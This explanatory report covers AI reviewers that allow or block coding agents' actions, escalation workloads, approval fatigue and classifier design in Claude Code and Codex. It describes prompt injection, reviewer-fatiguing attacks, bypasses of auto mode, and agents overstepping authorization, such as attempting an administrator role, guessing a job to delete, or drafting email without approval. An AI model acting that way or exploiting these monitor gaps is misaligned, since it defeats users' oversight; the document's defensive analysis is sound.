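# AI systems that recommend allow-or-block decisions and draft policies for other AI agents, and the risks of automated enforcement

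## What an AI reviewer is and how much authority it can hold

An AI reviewer is an AI model that judges whether another AI system's proposed action should go ahead. The need for one is recent. AI systems used to produce text for people to read, but many now run commands, send messages and change records faster than anyone can follow. Some AI systems also draft the rules that such actions must obey. In both roles, it matters a good deal whether the AI's output is advice to a person or a decision that takes effect by itself.

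A programmer might ask an AI system to tidy up a software project, and partway through, the system proposes to run `git push --force origin main`. This replaces the team's shared copy of the project with the system's own version, which can erase work that colleagues have added in the meantime. The request can get one of three answers. "Allow" lets the command run. "Block" stops it and sends the system a refusal, usually with a reason. "Ask a person" holds the command until the programmer says yes or no.

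### The basic terms

The system doing the tidying is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a University of Washington survey of permission systems, uses much the same definition. Each action an agent asks software to perform is a tool call. The force push is one tool call, and sending an email would be another.

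A policy is the full set of rules that determines which agent actions run, which stop and which go to a person. A small policy might let an agent edit files in one project freely, forbid it to force-push, and require it to ask before emailing a customer. Each of these is a standing rule, meaning that someone sets it in advance and it either decides a whole class of future actions or sends them to a person.

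A sandbox, by contrast, is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and commands the agent can access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In it, the agent can read files, edit inside a designated folder and run local commands, but has no network access. To download something, the agent has to request an exception. Sending that request to another reviewer, human or AI, before the action runs is called an escalation.

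A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A missed danger (a false negative) is when it allows a harmful action, such as a force push that erases a colleague's afternoon of work. A wrong block (a false positive) is when it stops a harmless one, such as running the project's own tests.

A dangerous action can come from an overeager agent or from an outsider's instructions. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example from inside the company. Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. In a prompt injection, an outsider places text in content that the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it. For example, a web page might include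 a line telling the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

### One verdict, or a rule for many

An AI reviewer's verdict applies to a single action, such as one force push. An AI system can also draft a standing rule, such as "block every force push to the main branch", which continues to apply long after people have forgotten writing it. A bad verdict does damage once, but a bad rule repeats the mistake every time it matches an action, usually without anyone noticing.

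People write bad rules too. Trębacz and colleagues found in OpenAI's internal traffic that a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. This rule is broader than it looks, because Python is a programming language and a command that starts with it can do almost anything. One configuration file held a standing permission to launch another copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

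A fixed rule is ordinary software that compares a command with a pattern and gives the same command the same answer every time. An AI reviewer's verdict comes from a language model that reads the surrounding conversation as well as the command, so the answer can change with the wording, with what happened earlier in the session, or from one run to the next. This flexibility is useful because a model can often tell whether the programmer asked for a force push, which no pattern can establish. Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, OpenAI's reviewer gives up determinism for expressivity.

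Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both an AI reviewer and fixed rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if the user types "don't push", the reviewer treats that as grounds to block pushes, even those the default rules would allow. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The reviewer rereads the conversation at each check. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, it can drop the instruction, and the boundary is then lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

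Fixed rules can also fail, because they match the form of a command and can miss its effect. Claude Code has a built-in check for commands that would delete the user's home directory or the whole disk. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some of these commands, because it covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and other commands can delete the same files. A fixed rule does fail the same way each time, which at least gives someone a chance to find the problem and fix it.

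Rules that an AI system writes fall somewhere between the two. Michael and Roesner counted 12 of the 21 systems they surveyed as having deterministic enforcement. They left out systems in which a language model generates the enforcement code, because the model's output varies and hostile text can steer it. That standard is strict, since code written by a model behaves like any other code once it stops changing. But they are right that the output can still vary when the model drafts the code, even if it no longer varies when the code makes a decision.

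### Five levels of authority

AI reviewers can be sorted into five levels of authority by what happens if the person does nothing.

1. The AI advises on single actions. Its output is a recommendation ("block: this would overwrite two colleagues' work"), and the force push waits for the programmer. The programmer can overrule the advice in either direction before anything has happened.
2. The AI drafts rules, and a person adopts them. An unadopted draft has no effect. An adopted rule applies by itself, and reversing it means that the user or an administrator edits or deletes it. Whatever the rule let through in the meantime stays done.
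3. The AI decides routine actions and escalates the rest. This is where automated enforcement begins: verdicts take effect without a person's approval. A person still settles the escalated cases beforehand. In the routine cases a person can overturn a block afterwards, but not an approval, because the command has already run.
4. The AI decides all actions that fixed rules leave open. No request reaches a person. People can read the log, repair what they can, change the policy for next time or switch the reviewer off.
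5. The AI also changes the rules it enforces. Anyone who wants to reverse a decision must first work out which rule produced it, when that rule changed and what it was before. If the system offers no way back, nobody can reverse the change short of abandoning the system.

A higher level doesn't always hand over more than the one below it. A person who adopts one careless draft at level 2, like the `python` one, may give away more than a cautious reviewer at level 3 would.

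Users also can't always overturn a block. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one so that Claude may retry it. Codex is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its reviewer, a user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the retry goes back through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. A business can write its own section of that policy, which takes precedence over the individual user's version, so the final decision may depend on an administrator who isn't present.

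Revoking the authority itself is simpler. A Claude Code user can leave auto mode with a keystroke, an administrator can disable it for an organization, and Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers.

### How the products reached their current level

Claude Code and Codex had no AI reviewers until 2026. By default, Claude Code asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and people who clicked "approve" all day stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two alternatives: a sandbox, which was safe but needed configuring for each new capability, and a setting that turned off every permission prompt. Codex users faced a similar choice between frequent approvals and a "Full Access" mode. Both companies added an AI reviewer as an option between these extremes.

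Anthropic went first, releasing auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers on March 24, 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A separate AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks risky ones. Repeated blocks eventually prompt the user. At launch, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. It extended auto mode to the cheaper Pro plan in the week of May 18. In the first week of June, it offered auto mode as an opt-in on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode became generally available on July 10.

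The larger change came on August 14, when new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Hall (2026) reported the switch that day in *PSA*, on the technology site 9to5Mac. Version 2.1.283 then made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. That version was out by September 28, when Aleinikov (2026) described the new default in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, on his engineering blog. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. By August, Anthropic had also softened its advice, now recommending personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

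On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends automated enforcement to many people who aren't programmers. Anthropic planned to email Enterprise administrators before the default reached their organizations.

OpenAI released Auto-review in Codex in the week before April 30, 2026, when Trębacz and colleagues published their account of it. A second Codex agent replaces the person who would approve or deny each request to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June, Auto-review was off by default, and switching it on applied it to every tool in the session. OpenAI released a new version around the end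 of July, according to a footnote in Anthropic's August announcement.

In ordinary interactive use, both products are at level 3. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person therefore had to deal with three of the 10,000 actions, though Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the use and on how the sandbox is set up. Claude Code switches from the reviewer to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands.

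The same software moves up to level 4 when nobody is there to answer. Claude Code can run from a script, with no open session. If such a run uses auto mode and has no separate channel for approvals, no person reviews repeated blocks. The blocked action doesn't run, and Claude keeps working. Someone has to choose auto mode for these runs, because in recent versions they otherwise start in manual mode and refuse any call that still needs approval. A setting that Anthropic added on November 6 makes interactive sessions behave similarly, by denying any action that would have waited for a person's approval.

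Levels 1 and 2 still appear in small parts of both products. At level 1, when the main Claude agent delegates part of a job to a helper agent, the reviewer checks the helper's finished work. If it finds a problem, the report still goes through with a security warning at the top. The warning is only advice, although it goes to another agent. At level 2, OpenAI suggests that users ask Codex to analyze the records of past reviews before they change a policy themselves.

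A product's labels are not a reliable guide to its level. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", which most people would take to mean that a person approves. Michael and Roesner watched Claude create an email draft under that setting without asking anyone, and the technical record of the call was tagged `approvalRequired: false`. Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the request. Users could stop this behavior only by blocking the tool entirely.

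Level 5 exists mainly in research. Two of the proposals in the survey update their policies from the user's decisions to allow or deny particular actions, and give the user no way to prevent or undo the update. Michael and Roesner object that this assumes a one-time decision holds for all future circumstances. For example, a user who approves one force push may not want to allow all of them.

Two changes to Claude Code in November affect how much authority an AI reviewer holds. On November 4, Anthropic made the setting "Judge risky actions" the default for the built-in tools of new agents that developers create with its setup command. Two days later, it tightened auto mode for many users who have turned off usage reporting. If Anthropic's servers cannot check an action, Claude Code now asks these users or refuses, instead of falling back on its built-in classifier.

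The November 9 change goes the other way. In auto mode, Claude Code now turns on "mods" that Claude writes, which are small extensions that alter how Claude Code behaves, without asking the user. Anthropic also documents that a mod the user has installed can approve some actions. If a mod that Claude writes can do the same, the agent can supply part of the system that approves its own actions. This is not yet level 5, because the reviewer's own rules don't change. Some limits also remain. Claude saves these mods in a protected folder, so in auto mode the reviewer checks what goes into it, and an organization's policy still applies to the tool calls that a mod makes. But a model now makes the check on that folder, whereas a person previously had to approve the mod before it turned on.

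## Whether review can keep up with the number of agent actions

Review can fail to keep up in two ways. Requests can arrive faster than reviewers can answer them, which leaves agents idle, or reviewers can keep answering on time but stop reading the requests. Hiring more reviewers clears a backlog but does little about inattention.

### How many hours approval takes

The workload for people is a simple product:

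*hours of review = actions × share escalated × seconds per review ÷ 3,600*

The share escalated is the fraction of actions that a person has to approve before they run. In OpenAI's snapshot of its internal Codex use, this share is 7.2% (720 of 10,000 actions) if people approve everything that needs to leave the sandbox, and 0.03% (3 of 10,000) if the AI reviewer reviews those actions first. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex generally stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with the AI reviewer than without it.

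At the same ratios, a hypothetical firm whose agents perform 500,000 actions a day would need people to review 36,000 requests. At 20 seconds each, that is 200 hours of work a day, or 25 full-time employees. If an AI reviewer handled the requests first, about 150 a day would be left for people. These would probably be the harder cases, but even at five minutes each they would take 12.5 hours in total.

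The ratios could easily be less favorable. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, describes how an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built his own reviewer before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of pending actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. At that rate, people at the hypothetical firm would still have 3,600 cases a day to review.

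| Arrangement | Requests reaching people each day | Hours at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox, people approve everything | 500,000 | 2,778 |
| Sandbox, people approve the exceptions | 36,000 | 200 |
| Sandbox, AI reviewer passes on 10% | 3,600 | 20 |
| Sandbox, AI reviewer at OpenAI's ratios | 150 | 0.8 |

The sandbox removes far more requests than the AI reviewer does, so OpenAI advises users who get too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, such as by adding a scratch folder the agent can write to or allowing a narrow command like `cargo test`. The table also measures only the amount of review work. A dangerous action that the AI reviewer wrongly approves isn't among the 150, because it never reaches a person.

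Twenty seconds per review is an assumption, and some people are much faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group had to approve or deny all 18 of the assistant's actions, which took them 142 seconds on average, or just under 8 seconds per decision. At that speed, the firm's 36,000 requests would take 79 hours instead of 200. But seven of the 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond what the user had asked for, and this group approved 40% of those.

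### Deciding in advance with rules

If there are too many requests to review, the firm could try to settle them beforehand, but that also takes work. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents find and call tools. If the firm offered all 538 to agents in ten roles (billing, customer support and so on) and decided separately what each role may do with each tool, it would have to set 5,380 permissions. At one minute each, that would take about 90 hours.

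Ninety hours is less than half the time the firm would spend on a single day of manual approvals, but it doesn't cover later changes. Whenever a tool's capabilities change, the firm has to review ten permissions again. A new server with 15 tools, the average in Yan's collection, adds 150 permissions, which take two and a half hours to review. One minute per permission is also optimistic for a tool whose name and description don't make its effects clear.

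Broader rules are quicker to write. A second group in Yan's study set four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". Ten roles would then need 40 rules rather than 5,380.

However, the 35 people in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions until the requests came back as prompts. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but including the time spent writing rules, the group took 129 seconds, compared with 142 for those who approved everything by hand. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects the time savings to grow over a longer period because people write the rules only once. That seems right, but the savings will stay modest for people who keep choosing "ask" instead of allowing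 or blocking requests.

### How much people catch

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, and 97% by the time Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026. By themselves, these figures are weak evidence that people click without reading, though they are often taken as proof. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so careful reviewers would also approve most of them. OpenAI's AI reviewer approved 99% of the requests in its snapshot, and boredom is not a plausible explanation for that rate.

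More suggestive evidence comes from within Claude Code, where users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But users reject plans for many reasons, including taste. To find out whether they are reading what they approve, researchers would need to insert a dangerous command and record whether users reject it.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

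The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both allowed 110 commands, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Adding a human reviewer as attentive as these testers to the AI reviewer would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

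Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is usually called approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as requests accumulate. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers already missed about five in six dangerous commands early on.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to people in general. Anthropic sells the product that did best in the comparison. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the code disappeared, and people who know an environment is artificial may reasonably care less about what happens in it. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, not from following one person as they tire.

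Yan's participants did much better, although nothing was at stake for them either. Those who approved every action by hand blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. They had only 18 decisions to make, described in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a stream of ordinary ones. People may simply look harder when they keep finding something wrong, in which case real work, where danger is rare, resembles Anthropic's setup more closely. (The wording of a prompt matters too, which a later section takes up.)

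*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) adds evidence from software projects with real stakes. It tracks 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Each review took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, which fits a growing queue better than closer reading. Some of the extra approvals may be justified if reviewers learned which agents to trust. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from approving a command that is about to run.

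Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes are not necessarily careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, but the difference was not reliable. For access to secrets and other sensitive files, 21% said they often approve without close review.

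Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check approval requests less. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so in many cases nobody would be able to find a mistake afterwards.

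People tend to rate their own diligence generously. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, in which 47.7% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim, a fifth approve by default, and a third admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another did read them and called it exhausting.

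### Avoiding the prompts

Many users let their agents run some commands without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt. It found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules as broad as the `python` rule that OpenAI found among Codex users. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

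Such rules aren't the only way users avoid review. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In those sessions, even the 13.6% catch rate would have been better than no checks.

An AI reviewer should be compared with the review that users actually do. Handing over approval may well make review worse if the user reads and understands every request, but almost any check is an improvement if the user turned off the prompts and forgot about it. Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses forgotten allow rules by ignoring those broad enough to run arbitrary code while the session is in that mode. It doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

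### A model of a reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to show how sending more actions to a person for review could make a system less safe.

An AI reviewer gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below some threshold run, and the rest go to a person. How reliably the person catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled:

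*r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the person's capacity, the number they can handle before their attention starts to slip. Up to C, they catch everything. After that, each request lowers their reliability by two percentage points until it reaches the floor r_min, which Turan sets at 20%. With a capacity of 25, the person's reliability falls to 60% after 45 requests and reaches the floor after 65.

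A dangerous action can therefore get through if the AI reviewer scores it too low and lets it run, or if it goes to the person, who misses it with probability 1 − r(ℓ). Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, because the person has more requests to review and less attention for each.

When a reviewer is past capacity, sending them a request that is almost certainly harmless increases the number of dangerous actions they can be expected to miss. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions, ten dangerous actions are still to come, and one more request lowers the chance of catching each of those by two percentage points. That request adds 0.2 expected misses, so it is worth sending only if reviewing it would prevent more than 0.2 expected misses. At 60% reliability, the request must have more than a one in three chance of being dangerous.

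Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labeled agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through at the best escalation rate and when every action went to the person.

| Capacity (requests) | Best share to escalate | Danger getting through at the best share | Danger getting through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
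| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to bothering a person about a safe action and 50 to letting through an action that should have been blocked. If the person never tired, the policy with the lowest penalty on these 125 actions would instead be to escalate almost everything.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious policy sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and after 50 filler actions the malicious one gets through 40% of the time. With a policy that sends the reviewer only 26% of routine actions, the attacker's success rate stays at zero until there are about 100 filler actions, but by 250 both policies do equally badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind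 researchers, who anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

These results come from a model, not a study of people. Turan states that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires, and chose the slope and the floor without fitting them to data. The modeled reviewer also never recovers, even after a night's sleep. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, whereas OpenAI's reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it saw, so the 64% is not a reliable estimate for other systems.

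Anthropic's study makes the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything look especially doubtful. Its testers caught about 17% early in a session, less than the reviewer in Turan's model catches when completely exhausted. If real reviewers perform similarly, cutting the number of requests will only improve their performance from very bad to bad. The model's more durable lesson is that each approval request not only takes time but also leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next one.

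### What slows an AI reviewer down

AI reviewers don't tire in this way. In Anthropic's study, auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session was. A company can handle more requests by running more copies of the reviewer, but each check still takes time and uses tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage.

How long a review takes depends heavily on the reviewer's design. The reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent it checks takes 3.75 seconds for the step itself. In *StateMirror* (2026), general-purpose AI judges take a median of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds and use between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action. Those judges were looking for tool calls that refer to things that don't exist, not for danger, but a safety reviewer would also spend time and tokens reading the context. At those rates, our hypothetical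 firm's 36,000 reviews would use between 68 million and 691 million tokens a day. Without a sandbox to settle the other 464,000 actions, those would need review too, and the upper figure would be 9.6 billion.

The delays add up over a task. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system and has an AI model decide on the critical ones. The model made 7.8 decisions per coding task on average, which raised the cost by 38% and the time from 60 to 108 seconds. A rival system, which called its model almost 64 times per task, raised the cost by 364% and the time by 356%.

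The practical way to speed up AI review is to use it on fewer actions. *ToolFence* (2026) uses fixed checks for calls that match an approved outline of the task and keeps AI review for the rest. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as with no defense, compared with 12.95 times for a heavier design. Claude Code similarly skips review for file reads and edits inside the project. For everything else, it runs a quick yes-or-no filter first and reasons at length only if the filter flags the action. At launch, Anthropic described the effect on cost and speed as small. Since August, it has covered the cost for Pro, Max and Team users.

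If the check produces no verdict, for instance because it times out, Claude Code denies the action rather than run it unreviewed, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. This is the safe choice, but a reviewer outage can then stop harmless work. OpenAI's Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe.

The AI reviewer can't settle every case. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials, but three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end its current turn. If stops are independent and occur at OpenAI's ratio of 3 per 10,000 actions, an overnight run of 1,000 actions has roughly a one-in-four chance of stopping at least once to wait for a person. Under manual approval, the same run would stop about 72 times. Even a single stop can leave the agent idle for hours, though, if it comes at 10:30 in the evening and nobody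 checks until morning.

The firm's 150 daily cases are harder to staff than they might seem because they arrive at any hour and from every department. A general reviewer on the night shift may not know whether the billing team wanted a set of records deleted. The person who gave the agent the task would know, but may have handed it over in order to go home.

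## How an AI reviewer decides on one action

In the billing incident described earlier, Claude Code's auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to use an administrator role when the user had asked for read-only access. Anthropic puts the block down to that mismatch. Its account leaves out the command itself, so suppose it was this one, which would give a role called `finance-reports` every permission in an Amazon cloud account:

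`aws iam attach-role-policy --role-name finance-reports --policy-arn arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess`

Before running a command like this, Claude Code goes through several checks in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. Most actions never reach an AI model.

### Checks that come before the model

Claude Code first checks the command against the rules the user and the organization have written. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule normally lets the command run at once. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as the `python` one, but keeps narrower ones.

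Some of those narrower rules are still broad. Anthropic's list of the kinds of rules it suspends doesn't include a rule that allows every command starting with `aws iam`. A user who had written one to save time would apparently have given the agent administrator rights without any review. The `classifyAllShell` setting closes this gap by suspending all allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on, so every shell command has to wait for a verdict.

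The next exemptions cover reading files and most edits inside the project. Tools for reading, searching and navigating code are exempt because they can't change anything. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect the edits through version control, and that a model shouldn't slow down routine coding.

The billing command fits neither exemption because it changes a cloud account. But if Claude had written the same administrator role into a configuration file in the project, that edit would have gone through unreviewed. The model could have reviewed the change only later, when Claude tried to push the file or apply it to the account.

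Changes to a few files inside the project need review, even when an allow rule covers them, because the files affect what happens later. These files include the `.git` folder, the scripts that run whenever a shell starts, and Claude Code's own settings.

### A fast filter and a slower second look

Whatever remains goes to the classifier, auto mode's AI reviewer. At launch this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

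In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter told to lean towards blocking. If it flags a command, the second stage gives the model the same text again but changes the final instruction, telling it to reason carefully before deciding.

The first stage would very probably flag the billing command, but it would also flag many harmless ones. The second stage is there mainly to clear those. In Anthropic's launch tests, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, though it also let through a few additional dangerous ones.

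The two prompts are identical up to the last instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the processing from the first. However, nothing double-checks an approval. If the first stage wrongly passes a command, the second stage never reviews it.

### What the classifier sees

For the billing command, the classifier would receive the user's request for read-only access, the command itself, and Claude's earlier tool calls, except simple lookups. It would also receive the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of users' standing instructions for Claude. It wouldn't receive Claude's messages to the user, Claude's descriptions of its tool calls, or the results of those calls.

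Anthropic withholds Claude's words from the classifier so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. For example, Claude might have written that the administrator role was the simplest way to include billing access, or that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Either remark could sound convincing without changing what the command does.

Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier because hostile text usually gets in through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some web address "for validation", and the agent tries to obey. The classifier can block the action without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords off the machine.

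In other tests, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic included Claude's messages and the tool results, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives Claude's framing more influence over the verdict. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never gave that number, the agent may have found it by looking up the user's jobs or may have made it up, and the classifier can't tell which. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent guessed, trying to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have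 been someone else's.

Code repositories raise the same problem. Pushing confidential material to a repository is a leak if the repository is public but may be fine if it is private. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier assumes a repository is private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or something the classifier can read shows that it is public. If Claude looks up the repository and finds that it is public, the classifier doesn't receive that information because it is in a tool result. The user would have to state it in a message.

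Anthropic has since made some exceptions. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. Organizations can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. Both kinds of information come from software other than the agent, so the agent can't slant them.

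The agent has to read tool results to do its job, so withholding them from the classifier doesn't protect the agent. A separate check therefore scans the results for hostile instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. An attacker has to get past this scan and then steer the agent into an action that the classifier, which doesn't receive the attacker's text, will allow.

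Anthropic's documentation describes these inputs only for checks that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests, and this version may not withhold exactly the same information.

### What counts as permission

Under its instructions, the classifier should judge an action by its real-world effect, however the agent has packaged it. If Claude writes commands to a file and then runs it, the classifier should judge the file's contents, so putting the billing command in a script called `setup_billing.py` shouldn't make it more acceptable. If Claude joins several commands together, the classifier should treat the whole chain as one action.

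The classifier then decides whether the user authorized that effect, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's task. An administrator role would have let the finance team read its bills, but the user had asked for read-only access, and anything Claude adds on its own initiative counts as unauthorized until the user approves it.

Vague requests authorize very little. "Clean up my branches" doesn't cover deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block because it doesn't specify the branch. By the same standard, "go ahead with the permissions" probably wouldn't authorize the billing command, but "attach AdministratorAccess to finance-reports" probably would.

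An approval normally covers one action, unless the user says it should keep applying. Restrictions last longer. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", only a later message from the user lifts the restriction, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened.

This standard is sensible, but a language model has to apply it to whatever people type. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then misclassified a loosely related remark as consent.

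### Trusted places, block rules and exceptions

A user's message can't cover everything, so the classifier also follows a written policy. Anthropic supplies fixed instructions on how to judge actions, and organizations and users can customize what to trust, block and exempt. These entries are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic suggests describing the company's systems as one would to a new engineer. Users can write the entries by hand or have Claude Code draft them.

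By default, the classifier trusts only the folder Claude is working in and the remote repositories already connected to it when the session began. It treats every other destination as external, including the company's own storage, until someone lists it as trusted. The classifier doesn't trust repositories that Claude adds during the session, so Claude can't widen the trust boundary that way.

The default policy had more than twenty block rules at launch and has grown since. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or credentials, and bypassing other people's review. One rule blocks granting permissions in cloud accounts, which fits the billing command, though Anthropic doesn't say which rule stopped the real one.

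Some rules cover commands whose effect the classifier can't determine. For example, it blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if nothing in the conversation it sees shows what `$VAR` stands for, because the command might delete a temporary folder or a year of work. Claude can retry with the actual path written out.

When rules conflict, the classifier applies them in this order:

1. A hard deny blocks the action whatever the user says, and no exception applies.
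2. A soft deny blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request overrides it.
3. An exception lifts a matching soft deny. One of the defaults, for instance, lets Claude install software that the project already lists as a requirement.
4. An explicit request from the user lifts any soft deny that remains, provided it describes the exact action.

The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule against granting cloud permissions is a soft deny, so the same billing command could go ahead if the user had explicitly asked for an administrator role.

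Hard denies are useful when a user's apparent consent may be mistaken or too easy to obtain. But the classifier still has to recognize that an action is exfiltration before it can apply the rule, and it might miss a disguised leak.

The policy is also easy to weaken by accident. A user who adds a custom list of soft denies without the entry `"$defaults"` replaces the entire built-in list, including the rules against force pushes and production deployments. A developer can also add an exception that overrides one of their organization's soft denies, so the organization still needs an ordinary deny rule for anything that must never happen.

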